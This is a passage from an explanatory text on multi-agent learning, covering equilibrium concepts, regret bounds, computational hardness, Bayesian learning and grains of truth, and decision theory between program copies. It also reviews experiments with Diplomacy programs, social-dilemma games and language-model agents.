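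The second player must satisfy the same conditions. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between a correlated equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a referee picks one throw at random and tells both players to make it, so they always draw. A player who ignores the referee and always throws rock will win, lose and draw a third of the time each, which averages 0, the same as obeying. No other fixed throw does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told "rock" knows that the other will throw rock too and can win by switching to paper, so it isn't a correlated equilibrium.

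Learners can approach these equilibria without a referee, because their shared history can play the same role. Suppose each round of a long game is written on a card, and the referee draws a card at random. A player who ignored the cards and always played action a′ would gain, on average, what she would have gained per round in the real game by always playing a′ against the other side's moves. External regret measures the largest such gain. If every player has low average external regret, the deck is therefore close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

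Swap regret, from the last section, is the most a player could have gained by following a fixed rule that replaces some or all of her actions with others. By the same argument, low swap regret for every player leads to a correlated equilibrium. If the two players in the last example each play rock, paper and scissors 300 times over 900 rounds, each has an external regret of 0. But either player would have won all 900 rounds by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so each has a swap regret of 900.

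Hart and Mas-Colell remark, half in jest, that there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way players reach it. Nash equilibrium includes no coordination, so the learning rule has to supply it, and uncoupled rules don't supply enough. Correlated equilibria already include it. But the theorem about regret concerns the whole record of play and doesn't show that the players settle on fixed strategies. To reproduce the record's correlations afterwards, they need a shared source of randomness.

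### Faster ways to low regret

Reaching a correlated equilibrium used to take many rounds when players had many actions. In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed that a player can achieve low swap regret by running a separate copy of an algorithm such as Hedge for each action, but the number of rounds needed grows slightly faster than the number of actions. In a game with several moves, each complete plan counts as an action, so the player in the last section with 2⁵⁰ policies would need more than 10¹⁵ rounds.

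In 2023, Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein found a much faster method for such cases, as did Yuval Dagan, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich, working independently. Both teams published it in 2024. Their algorithms run several copies of a low-regret algorithm, some updating often and others only after long blocks of rounds, and the player picks at random which copy to follow. The number of rounds grows as a power of the natural logarithm of the number of actions, and that logarithm is only about 35 for 2⁵⁰ actions. But the power gets larger as the tolerated regret gets smaller. Halving the tolerated regret roughly squares the number of rounds, so the older method is still better for a player with few actions who wants high precision.

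When learners all use the same suitable algorithm, they can also do better than the worst-case bounds. Hedge's regret can grow like √T over T rounds against an arbitrary opponent. In 2025, Ashkan Soleymani, Georgios Piliouras and Gabriele Farina presented an algorithm whose regret grows only like log T if every player uses it, in any general-sum game with a single table of payoffs. The players then approach a coarse correlated equilibrium much faster, but they may still not approach a Nash equilibrium.

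### What a computer can find in reasonable time

Even a program that knows everyone's payoffs may be unable to find a Nash equilibrium quickly. In a general-sum game with two or more players, the problem is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but the known ways to find one may take too long. Solving such a problem is like walking through a building where every room has one or two doors, starting in a room with one door and looking for another like it. If you never turn back, you will eventually reach one, but you may have to pass through an exponential number of rooms first. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hardest problems in this class, but nobody has proved it.

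The difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium also limits learning. If simple learners always reached one quickly, we could compute it quickly by simulating them. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute. For two players with ten actions each, a computer can find either kind by solving a linear program with 100 unknown probabilities.

Much of this advantage disappears in stochastic games. Daskalakis, Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved in 2022 that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in PPAD. This holds even with two players who take turns. The token game suggests why, since only one player chooses at a time. A referee has nothing to correlate within a round, and stationary policies can't carry correlation from one round to the next. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in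 such a game is therefore just a Nash equilibrium.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee learners low regret in games of limited length, even if it only has to work when every player uses it. This holds with two players if policies depend only on the current state and time step, and with three if policies can use the whole history. It also holds when the game is known in advance and one central program chooses all the policies.

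The proof turns any ordinary two-player game into a stochastic game. If players who choose independently had low regret in the stochastic game, their record of play would be a mixture of a limited number of independent policies. A computer could quickly extract an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game from that mixture, but finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

The V-learning algorithm avoids this obstacle by aiming for a slightly different goal. The players first learn independently, each seeing only the states and her own actions and rewards. Afterwards, they use shared random numbers to combine the policies they tried into a coarse correlated equilibrium. The resulting policy is not stationary, because what a player does can depend on the time and on earlier events. Foster and colleagues point out that V-learning does not give the players low regret while they are learning,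 so their results during that time may be poor.

### Games in which learning settles down

Convergence is possible in some classes of games, such as potential games. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes her action, a single function shared by all players, called the potential, changes by the same amount as her payoff. If players take turns improving their own payoffs, the potential rises with each improvement. A finite game has only finitely many combinations of actions, so the improvements must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium.

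Every common-payoff game is a potential game, because the shared payoff is a potential. Games in which drivers choose routes are also potential games, as Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973, and so is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on mixed interests. Its potential is 0 if both players cooperate, 1 if one defects and 2 if both do, since each switch to defection gains the player 1. Learners who keep making changes that raise this potential will reliably end up defecting, so convergence doesn't mean the outcome is good.

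Hart and Mas-Colell and Garrido-Merchán list several other classes with guarantees:

| Class of game | Defining property | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | One player's gain is the other's loss | Average strategies of low-regret learners |
| Potential | One function tracks all incentives | One-at-a-time improvements, and beliefs in fictitious play |
| Dominance-solvable | Removing dominated actions step by step leaves one outcome | Suitable uncoupled rules |
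| Supermodular | Higher actions by others make higher actions more attractive | Best responses that start from everyone's lowest or highest action |
| Monotone | The slopes of all payoffs together pull towards one point | Current strategies, if players look one step ahead when adjusting |

The Up and Down game is dominance-solvable, with Down-Left as the one outcome that remains.

Fewer guarantees carry over to stochastic games, which have several states. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich, 2005) studies a version of Q-learning that uses a correlated equilibrium in each state instead of the highest value. Some variants provably converge in zero-sum and common-payoff stochastic games. Agents who each gradually improve their own policy can also reach a Nash equilibrium if the game has a single potential across all its states. But a stochastic game may lack such a potential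 even if the payoffs in every state form a potential game, because actions also affect which state comes next.

Hart and Mas-Colell explain why their theorem need not hold for special classes of games. A player who knows that a game belongs to such a class knows something about the other players' payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, she can work out the other player's payoffs by reversing the sign of her own. An uncoupled rule designed for that class can use this knowledge without observing the other player's payoffs.

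## Can another agent be treated as one more uncertain part of the environment?

A player who can't count on reaching an equilibrium may not need one, because she could treat the other player as she treats the weather, judging how likely each of his actions is and choosing the action with the best average result for her. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored what follows if game theory is built on such personal probabilities.

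In the game of Chicken, suppose a driver gets 6 if both drivers swerve, 2 if only she swerves, 7 if only the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. If she thinks the other driver will swerve with probability q, swerving gets her 2 + 4q on average and going straight gets her 7q, so she should go straight if q is above 2/3. At q = 0.8, going straight gets her 5.6 and swerving 5.2. She can decide this way without working out which of the game's three equilibria to expect.

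This calculation uses only her own payoffs, so it is the same whether the other driver is an enemy, an ally or a coin. Kadane and Larkey noted that, on this view, it matters little whether a game is zero-sum or has more than two players. Repetition matters more, because she then needs probabilities for how the others will react to her actions. They granted that a player also has opinions about what the other thinks of her, but in a single game those opinions can't change her best choice once she has settled on probabilities for his actions.

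### What the other player's rationality adds

John Harsanyi, who had extended game theory to players with private information, objected that treating another agent as one more uncertain part of the environment wastes evidence. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he argued that players often know that the others are rational and that the others expect them to be rational too. He thought equilibrium theory could guide expectations even when the others are not fully rational.

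The Up and Down game shows how such knowledge can help. If the column player has no idea what the row player will do and gives each row a probability of 50%, he picks Right, which earns him 1 on average, over Left, which earns 0.5. But if he knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational, he can rule out Up, her dominated action. He then picks Left and gets 1 instead of the 0 he would get from Right.

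Kadane and Larkey's approach lets a player account for the other player's rationality in the probabilities he assigns to her actions. They wanted to separate advice about how one player should act from claims about how the others do act, and they continued the argument in 1983 in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*. On their view, whether the others follow an equilibrium is a question of fact, and a player who has good evidence that they don't should use it.

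Knowing that the other agent is rational also doesn't always narrow down what it will do. In Chicken, both drivers can be rational, know that the other is rational, and still crash because each expected the other to swerve. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed in 1984 that common knowledge of rationality generally rules out only some strategies and need not lead to equilibrium.

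Robert Aumann brought the two sides closer in 1987 by proving that if rational players start from the same prior probabilities and differ only in what they have since learned, their play forms a correlated equilibrium. But someone who regards probabilities as personal has no reason to expect players to share a prior. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, a 1983 comment on the debate, called the two approaches virtually first cousins but held that their differences matter to managers making real decisions.

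Harsanyi's objection is strongest when rationality leaves only one reasonable expectation, as in the Up and Down game. When several are reasonable, a player needs other evidence about her opponent, and Kadane and Larkey's recipe can use whatever evidence she has. But the recipe doesn't include a method for finding the probabilities, which is harder with people than with weather because people are trying to predict her too.

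### Beliefs about beliefs

If her best action depends on what he will do, and his depends on what she will do, she has to consider what he thinks she thinks, and so on. There are several ways to end this regress.

One way to predict an agent who is also predicting you is to assume that it reasons a fixed number of steps ahead. In one guessing game, everybody names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player guesses at random, which averages 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33, a level-2 player names 22, and the only equilibrium is for everybody to name 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, the average guess in the first round was about 37, so the winning number was about 24, and somebody who named 0 would have lost. But a level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1, so two level-2 players would each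 be wrong about the other.

Interactive POMDPs, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, apply a similar idea to decisions over time. In an ordinary partially observable MDP, the agent can't see the state, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. In the interactive version, the hidden state also includes a model of the other agent's payoffs and beliefs. That model may contain a model of the first agent, and so on down to a chosen depth. The agent can then plan as if it were alone, but it has to solve the other agent's problem for every model it considers. With 10 models at each of three levels, it has to solve on the order of 10³ = 1,000 planning problems.

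Equilibrium removes the regress of expectations about expectations by assuming that everyone's expectations are correct. It doesn't explain how the players came to have those expectations, though perhaps they could learn them.

### Learning to predict each other

A Bayesian player starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the other might be using. She updates these probabilities after every round and always plays a best response to her current beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if all players do this in an infinitely repeated game, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player must know her own payoffs and see everyone's actions, but doesn't need to know the others' payoffs. The main condition, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth, is that each prior gives a positive probability, however small,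 to the strategies the others actually use.

A small grain is enough because correct predictions raise its probability. Suppose she gives a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to her opponent's actual strategy, which is deterministic. Whenever he makes a move she thought less than 50% likely, the probability she gives that strategy more than doubles, because the strategy made the move certain. This can happen at most nine times, since ten doublings would raise the probability above 1. Once both players predict each other well, a best response to what each believes is nearly a best response to the other's actual strategy.

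More data may not help a player whose beliefs lack a grain of truth. Suppose she is trying to match her opponent in matching pennies and believes that he flips a coin of unknown bias, when in fact he alternates between heads and tails. After each heads, she thinks heads slightly more likely and plays it, but he then plays tails. When the counts are level, she guesses. Over 1,000 rounds she loses 500 for certain and breaks even on average in the rest, while growing surer that his coin is fair. A player who noticed the pattern could have won nearly every round.

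A player with these beliefs is following fictitious play, the rule from earlier sections. When two such players meet, each assumes that the other is flipping a biased coin, but both are adjusting to the other's past moves. Their beliefs lead them to use a strategy that neither considers possible for the other.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

To fix this, we need a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class that works for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a set round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The class also includes a strategy with no set round, which defects only if the other player does. Against such opponents, a player only has to decide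 when, if ever, to defect first, so her best response is in the class too. Two Bayesian players with beliefs over this class will either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

Once tit for tat is added, the class no longer contains a best response to every belief a player might hold about the other. Suppose both players have just defected, the discount factor is 0.9, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that he plays tit for tat and an 80% chance that he will never cooperate again. She could cooperate for two rounds to find out. If he never cooperates, she loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If he plays tit for tat, she loses 1 at first and then gains 2 in every later round, for a discounted net gain of 17. Her average gain is 0.2 × 17 − 0.8 × 1.9 ≈ 1.9, so she should try it. But no strategy in the enlarged class cooperates right after both players have defected. Adding her new strategy would change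 what her opponent should do, which might require another addition.

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general. In matching pennies, two players can't both learn to predict each other's next move with certainty, because both would then win every round. Nachbar proved for many repeated games that a class can't meet all of these conditions:

- Players learn to predict any opponent from the class.
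- The class includes simple variations of its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, which only ever takes actions that the random one takes with at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

Randomising does not solve the problem, because a Bayesian player has a reason to randomise only if two actions look exactly equally good. Suppose each player's payoffs include a small random bonus, so that winning with heads is worth 1.03 to the matching player instead of 1. She is then indifferent only if she thinks the chance of heads is exactly 2/4.03, or about 49.6%. Her estimate will almost never equal that number, so she plays one side for certain. An opponent who could predict her would exploit this, so the players must either fail to predict each other or fail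 to respond rationally. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this argument in 2001 and concluded that for almost all such bonuses, the players neither learn to predict each other nor reach an equilibrium.

### Reflective oracles

If two programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither ever finishes. Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs without running them, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A player can ask it whether a program will output 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal.

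The oracle can avoid an apparent paradox by randomising. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 50%, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers by a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle is allowed to randomise when the probability is exactly 50%.

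Players can use the oracle to choose their actions. Suppose heads is worth V(H) to a player and tails V(T), on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(H) − V(T) + 1) / 2,

and asks whether this is above 50%. With values of 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 55%, so the answer is yes and she plays heads. If the values are equal, the oracle picks for her, with odds that fit what everybody else is doing. Her best response is therefore itself a program that uses the oracle. The class of all strategies that such programs can carry out contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs about the class.

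The class avoids Nachbar's result because some of its random strategies have no deterministic counterpart. It avoids Foster and Young's result for two reasons. The class is countable, while their bonuses can be any real number, and the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value. No real program can match that precision. A program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is.

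In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved that its agents meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. They supplied the proof, extended the oracle to more than two actions, and showed that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round will come close to choosing heads and tails with equal probability, without being instructed to randomise.

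However, all players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Sharing an oracle amounts to sharing a convention for breaking ties, which even allies may lack, as an earlier section showed.

### When the game is unknown too

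A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play matching pennies without knowing it. The player who wins when the pennies match repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The matching player therefore wins two-thirds of the rounds, but could win all of them by always playing heads. Each agent is convinced that departing from its routine would probably mean zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else, and they never collect evidence for the truth even though their priors include it.

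Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. Because it sometimes acts on unlikely hypotheses, it keeps exploring. If all agents do this within the oracle's class, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even if they don't know at first that other agents exist.

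The result compares each agent with the best it could do from its current position, so it leaves out anything the agent permanently lost while exploring. It also gives no useful limit on how long learning takes.

### Playing against a copy

The analysis so far has assumed that a player's own choice gives her no new information about the other player's simultaneous choice. That assumption can fail when both run the same program. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that people rarely face an exact copy of themselves, but software is routinely copied, for instance when many users let the same program act for them.

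Suppose a program plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the copy's action as fixed, so defecting is better by 1 point whatever the copy does, as it is against any other player.

Evidential decision theory treats the program's own action as evidence of the copy's. If the two actions match with probability r, whichever action the program takes, cooperating earns 3r on average and defecting earns 4(1 − r) + r = 4 − 3r. Cooperating is therefore better if r is above 2/3. With an exact copy, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. With a near-copy that matches 90% of the time, cooperating earns 2.7 on average and defecting earns 1.3.

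Both theories maximise expected payoff, so Kadane and Larkey's method doesn't determine which one to use. The theories differ on whether the player needs a single probability for the other agent's action or a separate probability of that action for each action she could take herself. In the weather case, the two approaches are equivalent.

Defenders of the causal view say that an action can be evidence of an outcome without causing it. If a gene caused both a love of smoking and cancer, giving up cigarettes would be evidence that one lacked the gene but wouldn't prevent the disease. Defenders of the evidential view reply that a copy must make the same choice as the original, so one can't defect while the other cooperates, which is the outcome that makes defection attractive. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since Robert Nozick drew attention to the conflict in 1969.

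Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build the evidential view into a theory of learning. Their agents treat themselves as part of the environment. Each considers whole "universes", which describe its own behaviour together with everyone else's, and updates on its own actions as well as on what it observes. If it gives weight to universes in which the other player runs the same program, it takes its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate too. A preference for simple hypotheses increases that weight, because describing one program used twice takes less space than describing two different programs.

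Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a new kind of equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to beliefs that allow for these similarities. Mutual cooperation between copies can then be stable even in a single round. The proof again requires a grain of truth, this time in beliefs about universes that include the agent itself. They construct a suitable class of universes using an alternative to reflective oracles, but no computer could run their most general agents exactly either.

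### What learning programs do

Learning programs aren't designed to follow either theory, but their behaviour can resemble one or the other. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested standard algorithms on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The algorithms settled on the choice that maximises expected utility. Conitzer and Oesterheld list this among the methods that lead to evidential behaviour.

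In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) reached a different result for agents that learn the value of each action, as Q-learning does, in settings where rewards can depend on the agent's whole policy. They proved that such an agent can only settle on a ratifiable policy, which uses only actions that are optimal given that the agent has that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists, but in some cases the agent normally can't converge to one and so doesn't settle.

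The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies shows how this can hurt. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability p but draw their random numbers separately. The policy earns

3p² + 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p,

so always cooperating is best. But at p = 0.9, the rounds in which a copy cooperates earn it 2.7 on average, and those in which it defects earn it 3.7. A learner that compares these numbers will defect more often. Its copy does the same, and both drift towards 1. Only permanent defection is ratifiable.

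If the copies also share their random numbers, their actions always match. Cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns 1, so the same learner will cooperate. The outcome therefore depends on how the programmers set up the exploration, a detail that appears in neither decision theory.

A learner can avoid the drift by comparing whole policies, much as de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm did against tit for tat. If both copies cooperate throughout one long trial and defect throughout another, each earns 3 per round in the first and 1 in the second. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also argues for evaluating policies more directly, and presents an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems that plans for the worst case among the possibilities it can't rule out. But comparing policies helps only while the copies change policy together.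 If one has since received different training, it may keep defecting while the other cooperates and gets 0.

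## What happened when AI agents built for one setting were placed in another?

An agent that does badly with new partners may have learned to expect the wrong behaviour from them, or it may just be a weak player. An experiment can tell these apart only if it changes one thing at a time. It can keep the training method and change the kind of game, or keep the game and change the partners. The Hanabi and Overcooked tests changed the partners in cooperative games. Diplomacy, a board game in which players both cooperate and compete through shifting alliances, allows both comparisons.

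### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another unit's move, even a rival's, but only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk. If the game ends in a draw, a player's score is her number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all players' squared numbers, so survivors with 12, 12 and 10 centres get 37%, 37% and 26%.

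The seven players' scores always add up to 100%, but two neighbours can both gain at the expense of a third, so the players aren't all enemies of one another. The minimax theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only two-player games.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy entirely by self-play, without any human games. Players often have more than 10²⁰ legal moves per turn, so DORA starts with a small set of promising moves for each player. It estimates how good the resulting positions are for everyone, finds an approximate equilibrium for that one turn and plays it, then trains its networks on the result. This method replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with an equilibrium, and it isn't guaranteed to work with seven players.

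In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players. It won all 13 of its games as Austria, and its average score, corrected for luck, was 78%. But a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90% of their games, so DORA was not playing close to minimax. Attackers had similar success against KataGo.

The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and tested it against SearchBot, a strong earlier program based on human games. They also tested a program that used DORA's basic method but started from human games. One copy of a program played against six copies of another, so an equally good player would average 1/7, or 14.3%:

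| Lone player | Six others | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Program started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Program started from human games | 0.5% |
| Program started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Program started from human games | 2.2% |

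A lone SearchBot gets only 1.1% among six DORAs, though it should do well there if DORA were simply weaker. The two DORA runs, which differ only in their random starting point, are even better evidence that strength doesn't explain the results. Each scores well below 14.3% as the outsider, whereas a difference in strength would have put one of them above that mark. The runs seem to have learned incompatible habits, such as which of two neighbouring units attacks and which supports, much as the Hanabi agents learned incompatible hints.

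The comparison between the two versions has a weakness, however. DORA faced people in the two-player game but only programs in the seven-player game.

### Anchoring play to human games

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a later tournament in which 62 people played 200 seven-player games, each with six people and one program. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. DORA averaged 13%. Its training method had produced a program that beat top players in the two-player game, but in the seven-player game it produced only an average player among beginners and experts.

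The researchers' own program, Diplodocus, also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from human habits. Let τ be a policy that imitates human games and π the policy a player is considering. The player maximises

expected payoff of π − λ · KL(π ‖ τ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ. If Q(a) is the expected payoff of move a, the best choice is to make π(a) proportional to

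τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ).

Ortega and Legg's formula for friendly and hostile machines has the same form, with β in place of 1/λ. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10%, but the rarer one would raise the player's expected score by 2 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives the rarer move a 12% probability. This rises to 45% with λ = 0.01 and to almost 100% with λ = 0.001.

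Diplodocus models the other players as having different values of λ, so that some stick closely to human habits and others depart from them when they would gain by it. It uses a very low λ for its own moves after the first turn, so it can predict human-like play from others without being bound to play that way itself.

The tournament and a separate test among programs compared several ways of using human games:

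| Training | Average score among programs | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human games (DORA) | 13% | 13% |
| Self-play started from human games | 15% | not tested |
| The same, with human-like candidate moves throughout training | 20% | not tested |
| Best response to a fixed imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Self-play anchored to human games (Diplodocus, two versions) | 28–29% | 26–27% |

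Starting from human games helped little by itself, because self-play then drifted away from how people play. The program in the fourth row treated the other six players as a fixed process, which turns the game into an MDP. Real people react to what the program does, so this model is also wrong, but it worked better than DORA's assumption that people would follow its own equilibrium.

In the games with people, the standard errors are 3 to 4 points. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, but its lead over the fixed-imitation program could be due to chance. The results also don't show whether anchoring helped mainly by making alliances work or by predicting attacks, since better predictions help with both. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the one they would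 most like to cooperate with.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private before each turn. The program, Cicero, uses the board and the conversation to predict what the others will do, plans its own move, and then writes messages that fit the plan. Filters remove messages that make no sense or would reveal too much.

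In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and it pulls back too. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts an attack and keeps its armies in place. If England asks it to vacate two important positions, Cicero moves its fleet away but keeps its armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable. An agent that assumed England was an ally would have vacated both positions, while one that assumed England was an enemy would have ignored its agreement to stop fighting.

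Cicero played 40 games in an online league, with an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No version without anchoring or without messages took part, so we can't say how much anchoring or messages contributed. Cicero considered its messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't plan for how a broken promise might affect a relationship later in the game.

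### When learners treat each other as part of the environment

The Diplomacy programs calculated what the other players might do, but many learning agents treat everything outside themselves, including other agents, as one environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when two such learners share a world in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Each learner used a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the action values.

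In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 each and grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam at the other. Two hits remove the other player for a set time but earn no reward. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when hits removed a player for longer.

Scarcity matters because it determines whether removing a rival gets a player more apples. Suppose a hit removes the rival for long enough that the player could collect at most 20 apples. If only 10 grow in that time, removing the rival raises her share from about 5 to 10. If 60 grow, she can collect 20 whether or not the rival is there, so the time she spends aiming is wasted.

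Cooperation in such a game is a property of a whole policy, not of a single action. The researchers therefore took peaceful and aggressive policies from different training runs, let them play each other, and recorded the average payoffs: R if both are peaceful, P if both are aggressive, and T for an aggressive player against a peaceful one, who gets S. They called a game a sequential social dilemma if

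R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 meets all these conditions. Most of the dilemmas found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Patience makes cooperation easier in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the game Gathering, more patient learners were more aggressive. Shooting a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it can collect apples without competition, and these learners did not reason about how the rival would learn to respond.

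Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves hunt the same prey and get more if both are nearby when one catches it. In each game, the larger network was better at the harder behaviour, which was aiming at a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

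The experiments varied the environment and the learners, but none of the agents modelled each other's learning. The results therefore show how independent learners came to behave, but not how much of their aggression came from ignoring the other side. Even two agents that predicted each other perfectly could still choose to shoot in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Changing only the partners

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, isolated the effect of the partners. Agents could practise without limit in Melting Pot's games, of which this first version had 21, and were then tested in the same games with players they had never met. The agents being tested were sometimes the majority and sometimes the minority. The researchers rescaled the results of each test so that the worst agent, often one that acted at random,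 got 0 and the best, often one trained on the test itself, got 1.

The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, giving each agent either its own reward or an equal share of all rewards. Sharing rewards turned a mixed game into a common-payoff game during training. With two of the algorithms, agents did about equally well either way during training in versions of the stag hunt and of a game in which players want to meet but prefer different places. With unfamiliar players, the scores of agents trained on shared rewards fell much closer to the level of random play. These agents had learned only to cooperate, and players who didn't cooperate took advantage of them.

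The stag hunt payoffs in the first section show how this can happen. Two learners who share rewards will settle on stag and get 4 each. If one of them still hunts stag when paired with a partner who always hunts hare, it gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned by hunting hare.

Shared rewards had advantages elsewhere. In Clean Up, players pick berries, but someone has to clean a river to keep the berries growing. Only agents trained on shared rewards did significantly better than random in this game. On average, the unfamiliar players also earned more alongside such agents. Across all the games, though, sharing rewards lowered the agents' own scores. Part of that drop may instead have occurred because an agent that receives the average reward finds it harder to learn which of its own actions helped. This is less likely to explain the results in the stag hunt, where the practice scores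 were similar.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept the principle that agents know the game and only the social situation is new. A contest based on Melting Pot drew 23 teams, whose final entries played 51 new scenarios. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) labelled the social abilities that each scenario requires and used the contest results to estimate how much of each ability an entry had. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no social abilities, and some lower-ranked entries were better at cooperating. The contest's organisers had also reported that the winner used hand-written rules for particular games. A high average in a contest like this is therefore weak evidence of skill at cooperating with strangers, although the estimates depend on how well the researchers labelled the scenarios.

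### Language-model agents with unfamiliar partners

A language model can play a new game without training on it, because a written description is enough. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to agents built on language models. The agents described their actions in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master determined what happened. The situations included agreeing on a pub, haggling over a price and organising workers for collective action.

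The entrants wrote only the code around a language model, such as a memory or a set of checks, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. They didn't know which situations or partners the final round would include. Some partners were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. The organisers designed the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding opportunities for mutual gain.

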